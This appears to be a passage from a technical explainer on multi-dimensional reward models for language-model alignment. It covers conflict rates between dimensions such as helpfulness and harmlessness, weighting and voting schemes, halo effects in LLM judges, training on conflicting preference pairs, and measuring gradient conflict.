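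On HelpSteer, both measurements worked well at the extremes. Training for correctness with a weight of 0.1 raised the correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706 and the helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. Brevity, which had by far the highest conflict rate, clearly traded off against helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1, the average answer shrank from 202 words to 41, and helpfulness fell to 0.573. At 0.8, helpfulness rose to 0.696, but the answers became more verbose than the starting model's.

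On UltraFeedback, both measurements wrongly suggested that the dimensions would improve together. Correlations were above 0.8 and conflict rates were below 0.2, but the policies got worse on the second dimension and wrote long, repetitive answers. The starting model averaged 234 words per answer, while the policy with the longest answers averaged 972. In that policy, 97% of answers repeated at least one four-word sequence.

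Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated the answers again from the same policies with repetition suppressed. Answers became about 50% shorter for HelpSteer and 59% shorter for UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer scores changed by at most 0.036 on average for any pair of dimensions, while the UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The policies trained for honesty and instruction-following now scored higher than the starting model on both dimensions at every weight. Those trained for truthfulness still scored below it on truthfulness, at 0.543 to 0.574 compared with 0.595.

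With repetition suppressed, the conflict rate seems to predict fairly well whether a dimension improves together with helpfulness. Six of the seven dimensions with a rate below 0.23 did so at every weight, and brevity, the only one above 0.5, never did. The conflict rate was also a better predictor than the correlation for verbosity. When longer answers counted as better, the correlation was negative, which suggested a trade-off, but verbosity and helpfulness favoured the same answer in most of the labelled pairs, and all six policies improved on both.

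But this reading depends heavily on ArmoRM. Suppressing repetition changes an answer's length, wording and content, and the same reward model scored both versions. The new answers may be better, or ArmoRM may just give repetitive answers lower scores. Its training data also included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and Tsoi and Dönmez write that only an independent judge could settle whether the UltraFeedback dimensions are compatible. They trained each policy only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings may correlate more strongly with length than the human ratings do. HelpSteer also has a separate dimension for verbosity, which may keep length from affecting the others.

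### When a conflict changes the winner

Best-of-several selection uses only the total score, so a conflict between two dimensions matters there only if it affects which response gets the highest total. Suppose response A scores 2 points higher than response B on the first dimension and 1 point lower on the second. With weights $w$ and $1 - w$ on the two dimensions, A's total minus B's is $2w - (1 - w)$, or $3w - 1$. A therefore wins if $w$ is greater than one third, ties if it equals one third, and loses otherwise.

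In general, if a response leads by $a$ on the first dimension and trails by $b$ on the second, the winner changes at

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

Answer A scores 1.5 points higher than Answer B on helpfulness and 2.0 points lower on harmlessness. If the two weights sum to 1, A has the higher total when the weight on helpfulness is above 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57. B therefore wins with equal weights, and A wins when helpfulness has a weight of 0.7.

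The same calculation for every conflict pair shows how much the results depend on the chosen weights:

| Pair | More helpful answer's lead on helpfulness | Its deficit on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness at which the winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A and E | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| D and E | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| C and E | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.89 |

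Suppose the developers think that any weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.6 would be reasonable. Two of the five conflict pairs change winner within that range. At 0.4 the order at the top is B, E, A, and the refusal beats the lock-picking instructions. At 0.6 the order is A, B, E. The other three conflict pairs have the same winner throughout the range. The share of pairs that change winner within a stated range of weights measures this difference directly, which the conflict rate of 0.56 does not.

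Weights mean little unless the dimensions have comparable scales. If every harmlessness score were multiplied by ten, so that the scale ran from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 4, A would need a weight of 0.93 on helpfulness to beat B. Lee and colleagues note that when a method labels pairs by their weighted total, the reward that varies most determines the label unless the rewards share a scale.

Real reward models differ in scale by this much and more. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces software for examining how reward models reach their scores, compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score. The typical difference between two responses' scores was 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 points for Skywork. An equally weighted sum of the two models' scores would be almost the same as Skywork's score alone.

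Developers can rescale each dimension by its range or standard deviation, or replace scores with ranks. Lee and colleagues tried rescaling by the range and a smoothed form of ranking in one part of their training method, and the resulting policies were about equally good. Ranking doesn't require knowing a reward's range in advance, but it discards some information about how far apart two responses are, and the formula for $w^*$ depends on those distances.

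### A response that is better on everything

If one response scores higher on every dimension, it should also have the higher total. Economists call a similar requirement for voters "unanimity". Researchers can test whether a reward model meets this requirement by collecting all the pairs in which one response scores higher on every dimension and counting how often that response has the lower total, which should be zero times.

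A weighted sum with positive weights always passes, because each difference is positive and so is each weight. A result above zero means the total comes from some other calculation or the code has a mistake, such as a reversed sign. The test is most informative for systems with a separate output for the overall verdict, since nothing in their design forces the verdict to follow the dimension scores.

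Multiplying scores gives a higher total to a response that is better on every dimension if all scores are positive, but may not if scores can be negative. Scores of −1 and −1 multiply to 1, while −2 and −2 multiply to 4, so the response that is worse on both dimensions gets the higher total. Weights that depend on the response can also cause this problem. For example, a response that scores (3, 1) with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a total of 2.8, while one that scores (4, 2) with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gets only 2.2, even though it is better on both dimensions.

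The test is easy to pass because it does not cover conflict pairs, and a sum can pass with absurd weights as long as they are positive.

### Majority votes can go round in a circle

Developers could avoid choosing weights by letting the dimensions vote, so that the response that leads on more dimensions wins. This also removes the problem of scales, because only the order of the scores counts. With three or more dimensions, however, the votes can produce a cycle. Here are invented scores for three responses:

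| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Y | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Z | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

X beats Y on correctness and harmlessness, Y beats Z on correctness and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and harmlessness. Each response wins one comparison by two dimensions to one and loses the other by the same margin, so there is no best response. A knockout contest would still produce a winner, but the result would depend on the order of the matches, because the response left out of the first match always wins the final. If X meets Y first, for example, X wins and then loses to Z.

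Each of the three dimensions ranks the responses consistently, so the cycle comes from the voting rule. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. If three dimensions ranked three responses independently and at random, a cycle would occur in 1 case out of 18, or about 6%. A tester can look for cycles by checking every group of three responses to the same prompt.

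A weighted sum, like any total score, can't produce a cycle. With equal weights, the order here is X, Z, Y. But the sum requires weights and comparable scales. If clarity counted three times as much as each of the other dimensions, the totals for X, Y and Z would be 9.0, 12.0 and 10.5, and Y would come first. Voting treats a lead of 0.1 and a lead of 3 alike, while in a sum, a large lead on one dimension can outweigh small deficits on two others.

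### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are the same for every prompt, although safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about grammar. ArmoRM, the frozen-trunk model that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early and influential attempt to let the weights vary. Its dimensions come from eight datasets. A small gating network, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, takes the trunk's representation of the prompt and produces a weight for each dimension.

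Miao and colleagues use the same design for their five dimensions. They first train the dimension scores on ratings and freeze them, then train the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. A softmax function turns the gating network's outputs into positive weights that add up to 1. With two dimensions, for example, outputs of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

If the locked-out question produced those weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, Answer A would win by 2.96 to 2.40, but if the weights were swapped, Answer B would win by 3.10 to 2.04. The answers and their scores on each dimension would be the same in both cases, so the gating network alone would determine the winner. One possible test is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the winner changes.

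The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so all responses to one prompt get the same weights. For each prompt, the total is therefore an ordinary weighted sum of the scores, which can't produce a cycle and passes the unanimity test as long as the weights are positive. Totals for different prompts use different weights, so comparing them makes little sense.

ArmoRM's correction for verbosity complicates this. Many of its dimensions gave higher scores to longer answers, and positive weights can't cancel that tendency. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores:

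$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity over a reference set of responses. The gating network then weighted the corrected scores.

In a simplified version with one other dimension, helpfulness, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, a response that scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 2.0 for verbosity gets a corrected score of 2.0. A longer response that scores 3.2 and 3.0 gets 1.7. The longer response has higher original scores on both dimensions but a lower corrected score, so it fails the unanimity test. This is not a mistake, because neither more nor less verbosity is always better. The test should use the corrected scores or leave verbosity out. The correction also works only on average, so a correlation of zero over the reference set does not guarantee that length has no effect on the scores for a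 particular kind of prompt.

### Weights that depend on the spread of the ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set fixed weights in *ENCORE* without training a gating network. Their reward model scores responses against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and low if most are the same. Ratings with higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

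ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the rule's entropy and $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy counts. Suppose there are two rules with five possible ratings. One uses all five equally often and has an entropy of 1.61. The other gives the same rating 90% of the time, divides the rest equally among the other four, and has an entropy of 0.46. Their weights are 0.36 and 0.64.

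ENCORE's weights are all positive, so it passes the unanimity test by design. The methods in this table differ in how they combine the scores of the same kind of multi-head model, so ENCORE's results show how much the weights alone can affect accuracy. The figures are pairwise accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench.

| Weighting | First starting model | Second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
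| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Gating network | 86.0% | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

ENCORE beat equal weights by 3.0 points with one starting model and by 5.4 with the other. The gating network gained only half a point over equal weights. Most of ENCORE's advantage with the first starting model came from one of the five groups of test pairs, in which accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The gain may therefore not hold for other kinds of prompts.

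The link between entropy and accuracy is an empirical finding about these rules and ratings, and there is no general reason for it to hold. The paper's supporting theorem assumes that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate the better response higher, which doesn't follow from high entropy. A rule could use all five ratings equally often and still always rate the better response higher. It would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy, but ENCORE would give it the lowest weight.

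A rule that always gives the same rating has an entropy of zero and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), considers this case unlikely in practice. Even if it occurred, the ranking would stay the same, because the constant rule would add the same amount to every total and shrink the other weights in equal proportion. A rule that almost always gives the same rating is a greater concern. On the few responses where its rating differs, its large weight can make it outweigh several other rules, whether or not the unusual rating is correct.

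## When disagreement is correct and agreement is an error

A lower conflict rate sounds like an improvement. The argument for treating it as one has five steps:

1. Every dimension measures how good a response is.
2. Two accurate measurements of the same thing agree on which response has more of it.
3. So when two dimensions rank a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong.
4. Opposed rankings also pull training in opposite directions, which makes the trained model worse.
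5. A reward model with a lower conflict rate is therefore a better one.

Two dimensions of a reward model can correctly rank the same answers in opposite orders, because dimensions usually measure different things. Suppose Answer A would help a locked-out resident more than Answer B would, but would also help a burglar more. A reward model that ranks A first on helpfulness and B first on harmlessness is right on both. Disagreement is more likely to be an error when the dimensions are helpfulness and correctness. Human raters in HelpSteer put only 2.7% of pairs in opposite orders on those two dimensions, so a reward model whose scores conflicted on 30% of the same pairs would be making many errors.

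If two measurements of the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which. But agreement doesn't show that either is right, because two dimensions can agree on a pair when both are wrong about it.

The evidence is mixed on whether opposed rankings harm training. Even if they always did, the scores could still be correct. Raising Answer A's harmlessness score would make training smoother only by hiding that answer's risk.

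The conclusion also has the awkward consequence that anyone can reduce the conflict rate to zero by copying the helpfulness score into the harmlessness column.

### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

Suppose that people label 1,000 pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their labels conflict on 200 of them.

Model A orders 80% of the pairs correctly on each dimension, and its errors on one dimension are independent of its errors on the other. On a pair with conflicting labels, its scores conflict if it gets both dimensions right (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) or both wrong (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%). That makes 136 of the 200 pairs. On a pair with matching labels, its scores conflict if it gets exactly one dimension right, which happens on 32% of the 800 pairs, or 256. The total is 392 conflicts, a rate of 39%.

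Model B ranks each pair the same way on both dimensions. It is right on 700 of the 800 pairs with matching labels. On each of the 200 conflict pairs, its ranking is right on one dimension and wrong on the other. Each dimension gets 100 of these correct rankings, so Model B's accuracy is 800 out of 1,000 on both.

Model C also ranks every labelled conflict pair the same way on both dimensions, with the same even split. Of the other 800 pairs, it gets 600 right on both dimensions and 200 right on only one, again split evenly.

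| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each dimension | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict rate (20% in the labels) | 39% | 0% | 20% |
| Joint accuracy on the 200 conflict pairs | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint accuracy on the other 800 pairs | 64% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Joint accuracy on all pairs | 64% | 70% | 60% |

Accuracy on each dimension can't distinguish the three models, and it can go much higher than 80% even if a model hasn't learned to separate the dimensions. If the labels conflict on a share $c$ of pairs, a model with one ranking for both dimensions can reach an average accuracy of $1 - c/2$, which is 90% here and 98.7% for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer.

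Model B's two scores never conflict, even on pairs where people saw a trade-off, so its perfect conflict rate is misleading. Changing the weights on the two dimensions would never change the winner of any pair, which means the second score adds nothing to the choice. Model A's scores do conflict on some pairs where people saw a trade-off, but only 128 of its 392 conflicts match the labels on both dimensions, and 256 are on pairs where people saw no conflict.

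Independent errors have this effect generally. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each dimension, it gets exactly one dimension wrong with probability $e = 2p(1-p)$, and its expected conflict rate is

$$c(1-e) + (1-c)\,e$$

If the labels conflict on 20% of pairs, a reward model whose dimensions are each 90% accurate will conflict on about 31%, and one whose dimensions are each 95% accurate will conflict on about 26%. A reward model that conflicts more often than its labels may therefore just be noisy. Labeling errors can also raise the conflict rate. If people's true preferences conflicted on 10% of pairs and each label were right 90% of the time, the labels would conflict on about 24%.

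Matching the labels' conflict rate isn't enough either, because Model C matches it with all its conflicts on the wrong pairs. The comparison with the labels has to be made pair by pair, with conflict pairs scored separately. Otherwise Model B looks best, because the 800 easier pairs give it the highest joint accuracy over all 1,000.

### Do judges notice a real conflict?

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Multi-Crit* on 25 models that judge answers to questions about images. Some questions need free-form answers, such as captions, and others need reasoning, as in mathematics. Each model saw two responses and picked the better one on one criterion at a time. The reasoning questions, for example, had separate criteria for conciseness and for exploring alternatives, and a response that explores more alternatives is often less concise.

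Nine doctoral students spent 289 hours on the human labels, also judging one criterion at a time. Three people judged each sample, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed or if two agreed and the third called a tie. Agreement was 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On 315 of the final 425 prompts, the labels favor different responses on different criteria. Because the labeling was unusually careful, these conflicts are hard to dismiss as noise, which is further evidence that accurate dimensions can disagree. They don't show how common conflict is in general, because the researchers deliberately favored prompts that had it.

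*Multi-Crit* defines three measures. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. Among prompts with a labelled conflict, trade-off sensitivity is the share on which the judge gives opposite verdicts for at least one conflicting pair of criteria. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right. With two criteria per prompt, Model A would have a sensitivity of 68% and a matching rate of 64%. The sensitivity is higher because it includes the 4% of cases in which Model A gives opposite verdicts but gets both wrong. Model B would score zero on both measures, while a judge that flipped coins would score 50% and 25%.

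The strongest judges reached a pluralistic accuracy of only 32.8% on open-ended tasks and 53.2% on reasoning. With about 3.3 criteria per prompt, guessing would give roughly 10%. If errors were independent, these results would imply accuracies of about 72% and 83% on a single criterion, so a judge can be fairly accurate on each criterion and still often misjudge at least one in the set. The judges date from 2025, and current models may well do better. The researchers discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, which made the test harder than ordinary use.

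Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning judges on a single overall preference per pair made them better at checking answers against the image, but not at following separate criteria. Fine-tuning for reasoning made judges less sensitive to trade-offs.

### Halo and discriminant validity

Researchers have long found Model B's fault in human ratings. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and leadership correlated too closely to be separate judgements. He called the cause a halo. A general impression, or one striking quality, influences the ratings of everything else.

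A high correlation between two dimensions doesn't prove halo, because good qualities often do occur together. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the classic test in 1959, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. It requires at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. Here is an invented example, with human raters and a reward model as the methods:

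| | Human helpfulness | Human harmlessness | Model helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human harmlessness** | 0.20 | | |
| **Model helpfulness** | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| **Model harmlessness** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same quality. The correlations of 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness are reasonable evidence of it. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different qualities stay distinct, so those two correlations should be higher than the correlations between different qualities. But the model's harmlessness score correlates with human ratings of helpfulness as strongly as with human ratings of harmlessness. The model's two scores also correlate with each other at 0.85, while human ratings of the same two qualities correlate at only 0.20. The two scores therefore seem to measure mostly the same thing.

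Human ratings can also suffer from halo, which makes them a poor standard. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94. The two qualities may nearly coincide in those responses, or a general impression may have shaped both ratings. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, and almost no reward model could show discriminant validity against labels that correlate so strongly.

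### CorrGap

Language models that score texts can fail this test badly. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) cite earlier work on summaries in which a model's scores for one dimension followed human ratings of another dimension more closely than human ratings of the same dimension. They argue that even a model without this defect may be mixing dimensions, and propose a more sensitive measure, CorrGap.

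Halo should do little damage when a text is equally good on every dimension, and much more when it isn't. Suppose humans rate two summaries the same for relevance, at the 40th percentile of all summaries. The first has an average percentile of 45 on the other dimensions and the second has 90, so the gaps are 5 and 50 points. A judge swayed by good writing will score the first summary's relevance about right and overrate the second's.

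To calculate CorrGap for relevance, a tester computes this gap for every text. Among the texts with a given human rating for relevance, the half with the larger gaps goes into a "mismatched" group and the rest into a "matched" group. The tester repeats this for each possible rating, so that both groups have similar spreads of true relevance. CorrGap is the difference between the two groups in how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings:

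$$\text{CorrGap}_i = \left|\,\text{corr}_i(\text{matched}) - \text{corr}_i(\text{mismatched})\,\right|$$

If the correlation is 0.55 for matched texts and 0.35 for mismatched ones, CorrGap is 0.20.

Li and Chaturvedi first tested the measure on a method that should have almost no halo. FactScore breaks a summary into small claims and counts how many the source document supports, so fluency is unlikely to affect the result. With three different language models, its CorrGap was 0.05 to 0.06 and never statistically significant. Judges that reasoned about the same quality in ordinary prose had significant gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. When the researchers stopped balancing the groups by human rating, FactScore appeared to have significant halo with two of the three models, so the balancing matters.

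They then tested ten language models, using up to three prompting methods, on summaries, conversations, stories and digests of product reviews. Every combination had a significant gap on some dimensions, and in each of those cases the correlation was lower for mismatched texts, as expected from a halo effect. Average gaps ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. Larger models generally agreed more with people but didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

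A small gap can be misleading, because a judge that is inaccurate on both groups has little accuracy to lose on the mismatched one. The lowest average gap belonged to an 8-billion-parameter model whose scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. CorrGap should therefore be read alongside a measure of accuracy. Li and Chaturvedi also found that annotators agreed about equally well on both groups, which makes it less likely that the gap arises because mismatched texts are harder for anyone to rate. However, measuring agreement would not reveal a halo effect that all the annotators shared.

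Telling a judge to ignore the other dimensions barely changed the average gap. A method called DimCheck did slightly better by deleting passages about other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning and having the judge score the text again. Average gaps for three models fell from 0.16–0.18 to 0.14–0.16, with almost no change in accuracy.

These experiments used judges that write their scores as text, but the formula needs only scores and human ratings, so developers could apply it to the heads of a reward model using data such as HelpSteer2.

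### An audit that reversed its own result

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo differently, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies, three times each. The raw correlations between the five scores were high, from 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on all five. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals for different competencies.

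It averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with trained people who had rated American essays, whose average was 0.15. The judges' average was 0.116 higher, just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

The comparison had a weakness, because the models and the people had rated different essays on different scales. Sunkavalli then had the models score the American essays on the scales that the people had used, and calculated everything in one analysis. This reversed the result, with the models showing less halo than the human raters. On one set of essays, the median halo was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

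Even the halo figures for the same people changed, from between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone to between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with the models. A halo of 0.26 therefore means little by itself, and comparisons between studies with different scales or analyses mean even less. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers it an open question whether models or people have more halo.

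A comparison within one setup is safer. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, instead of all five at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same essays. Li and Chaturvedi's results suggest that separate calls don't fully solve the problem, since their judges scored one dimension at a time and still had significant gaps. Scoring all dimensions together clearly increased the average gap for one model, from 0.16 to 0.21, but hardly changed it for the other two.

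### Style scores that differ when they should tie

Halo makes dimensions agree too often. The heads of a reward model can also show differences that aren't there, as Model A's did. Zhang and colleagues studied this with RM-Bench, a test set in which some pairs of responses have the same style and differ only in a key piece of content. The heads for complexity and verbosity should give both responses in such a pair nearly the same score.

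One reward model was trained on HelpSteer2 ratings alone and another on those ratings plus 40,000 ordinary preference pairs. Each cell in the table gives the average of the better response's score minus the worse one's on same-style pairs, with the variance in brackets.

| Head | Ratings only | Ratings and preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
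| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

The variance in the first model shows that individual pairs often differ on verbosity, even though the average difference is zero. The complexity head varies more than the helpfulness head, although the responses in each pair are supposed to have the same style. If the total weights all five heads equally, this noise can decide the winner. Suppose the better response leads by 0.2 each on helpfulness and correctness, ties on coherence and verbosity, and trails on complexity by one standard deviation. That deficit is 1.14 in the first model, so the better response loses by 0.74. In the second model it is 0.33, so the better response wins by 0.07.

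With a 7-billion-parameter starting network, the average score on RM-Bench rose from 52.0% to 64.4%. The second model had both more data and a second kind of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Separate scores can also reveal a bias that a single score hides. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary reward model with one score and tracked the policy's answers with the heads of their combined model. The scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. A policy trained on the combined model's overall score improved on all five. This result is partly circular, because they used the same reward model to train the policy and to measure its improvement.

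### Keeping or removing conflict pairs

Some researchers have removed conflict pairs from their data because of the claim that opposed rankings make training worse. The experiments on this use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train policies. DPO applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

In DPO, as in reward model training, a label has a larger effect when it disagrees with the current ranking. When a conflict pair has both labels with equal weights and the policy favors the first response, the label for the second has the larger effect, so the pair moves the policy towards the second response. The two effects cancel only when the policy favors neither response, so the pair trains the policy not to favor either too much. With only one label, the pair would keep moving the policy towards the response that label prefers.

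Li and colleagues trained policies on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had conflicting labels, using two datasets and two ways of combining objectives. More conflict gave worse results on both objectives. With one of the methods, which trains a policy for each objective and averages their parameters, 90% conflict left the policies little better than before training. With less conflict, however, changing the weights between objectives changed the policy less, so developers had a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from.

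Deleting conflict pairs would remove more than half of one dataset, so Li and colleagues don't recommend it. Their method, SIPO, has the policy write and revise new responses, and keeps one only if it appears to beat both originals on every objective. For the locked-out question, such a response would have to help the resident more than Answer A and carry less risk than Answer B. The policy then learns to prefer the new response to each original. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the average harmlessness reward by 3.0 compared with other methods. It brought no improvement when applied to pairs without conflict.

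In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar criterion, under which the chosen response must score higher than the rejected one on every objective. They report detailed tests in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026). In one test, they took a policy already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different selections of pairs. The table shows how often the resulting policy answered harmful requests harmlessly and how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers over those of an earlier version.

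| Pairs used in the helpfulness training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs that fail the criterion | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only original pairs that meet it | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Newly built pairs that meet it | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Removing the conflict pairs preserved harmlessness but lowered helpfulness by 29 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may be one reason. The large improvement came from sampling eight new responses per prompt and choosing the pair with the largest difference in helpfulness from all those that met the criterion. Adding back a small share of conflict pairs, around 5% to 10%, raised helpfulness further with little loss of harmlessness. Above 20%, harmlessness could fall below that of competing methods.

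In 2026, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* reported a seemingly contrary result. Using three language models and three datasets, the study compared a version of its method that could choose any pairs with one that had to avoid conflict pairs. Both versions used 1,800 labels per run. Avoiding conflict pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings, most of all on safety data with two of the three models. The paper's explanation is that the policy can never satisfy every label of a conflict pair, so the pair keeps contributing to training, whereas a pair without conflict stops contributing once the policy ranks it correctly. This shows that conflict pairs produce larger updates, which aren't always better.

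The three studies differ in ways that could account for their results. In the harmlessness test by Xu and colleagues, the pairs had only a helpfulness label, so nothing opposed the push towards riskier answers. The study with nine settings obtained labels for every objective and combined their gradients with a method designed to handle conflict. It also picked pairs on which the policy was likely to be wrong, while Li and colleagues sampled theirs without regard to what the policy had already learned. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is uncertain which matters most. The results do agree that the big gains in the studies that reduce conflict come from new, better responses, and that the evidence for simply deleting pairs is much weaker.

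Deletion also depends on identifying the conflicting pairs correctly. If developers filtered with Model A's scores, they would remove 392 pairs, 256 of which have no conflict in the human labels, and keep 64 pairs that do have a conflict. If they filtered with Model B's scores, they would remove no pairs.

All these experiments trained policies. Removing every conflict pair carries a further risk when developers train a reward model with several heads on chosen-or-rejected labels. A model with two identical heads could order all the remaining pairs correctly, so the training data would contain no evidence against Model B's single ranking. Model B would also get a perfect score on a test set filtered in the same way.

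## Measuring conflicting gradients in a shared reward model

A developer has to compare gradients to find out whether two dimensions push a shared trunk in opposite directions during training, because scores and labels don't show this. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine between them is negative. The paper covers image recognition and simulated robots, but the calculation is the same for a reward model.

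### The procedure

1. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the reward model's parameters at one point in training, and keep it fixed.
2. For each dimension, average the loss over a batch of labelled examples and compute the gradient of that average with respect to the trunk's parameters.
3. Compute the cosine for every pair of dimensions.
4. Repeat with fresh batches, and record the average and the spread.
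5. Repeat at several checkpoints, from early in training to late.

The main requirement is memory. A gradient has one number for each trunk parameter, so for a trunk with 8 billion parameters it takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a comparison needs at least two gradients.

The gradients should include only the trunk's parameters. As Shen and colleagues point out, each head receives gradients only from its own dimension, while the trunk accumulates them from all dimensions. Including the heads would lengthen both gradients without changing their inner product, so the cosine would move toward zero. For example, if two trunk gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, and each head's own gradient also has length 1, including the heads changes the cosine to −0.25.

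An average over batches can hide large differences between them, so the spread matters too. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports cosines between two training objectives averaged over 1,000 updates. The averages were −0.14 and −0.06 in two designs with separate networks for the objectives, and 0.41 in a design with a shared network. An average of −0.06 could come from 1,000 slightly negative values or from a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative ones.

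The choice of checkpoint affects how much conflict is measured. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that conflicts commonly become more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss is still falling. The share of conflicting pairs also depended heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and much less on the size of the network. One reason to expect late conflict is that the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero at the lowest point of the total loss. With two dimensions, each gradient is then the exact opposite of the other, so the cosine is −1 unless both are zero.

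### Opposed labels and the direction of the heads

With linear heads, it is possible to work out exactly when opposed labels on a single preference pair produce conflicting gradients.

Let $d$ be the trunk's representation of Answer A minus its representation of Answer B, and let $w_i$ be the list of weights in head $i$. Answer A's lead on dimension $i$ is then $w_i \cdot d$. Let the label $y_i$ be +1 if A is better on that dimension and −1 if B is. The Bradley–Terry loss is

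$$L_i = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w_i \cdot d}\right)$$

and its gradient with respect to $d$ is

$$-\,y_i\,(1 - P_i)\,w_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. The inner product of the gradients for two dimensions is therefore

$$y_1\, y_2\,(1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)\,(w_1 \cdot w_2)$$

Both factors of the form $1 - P$ are positive, so the sign depends only on the two labels and on whether the heads point the same way:

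| | Heads point the same way | Heads point opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label on both dimensions** | Gradients agree | Gradients conflict |
| **Opposed labels** | Gradients conflict | Gradients agree |

The cosine between the two gradients equals the cosine between the two heads, with its sign reversed if the labels are opposed.

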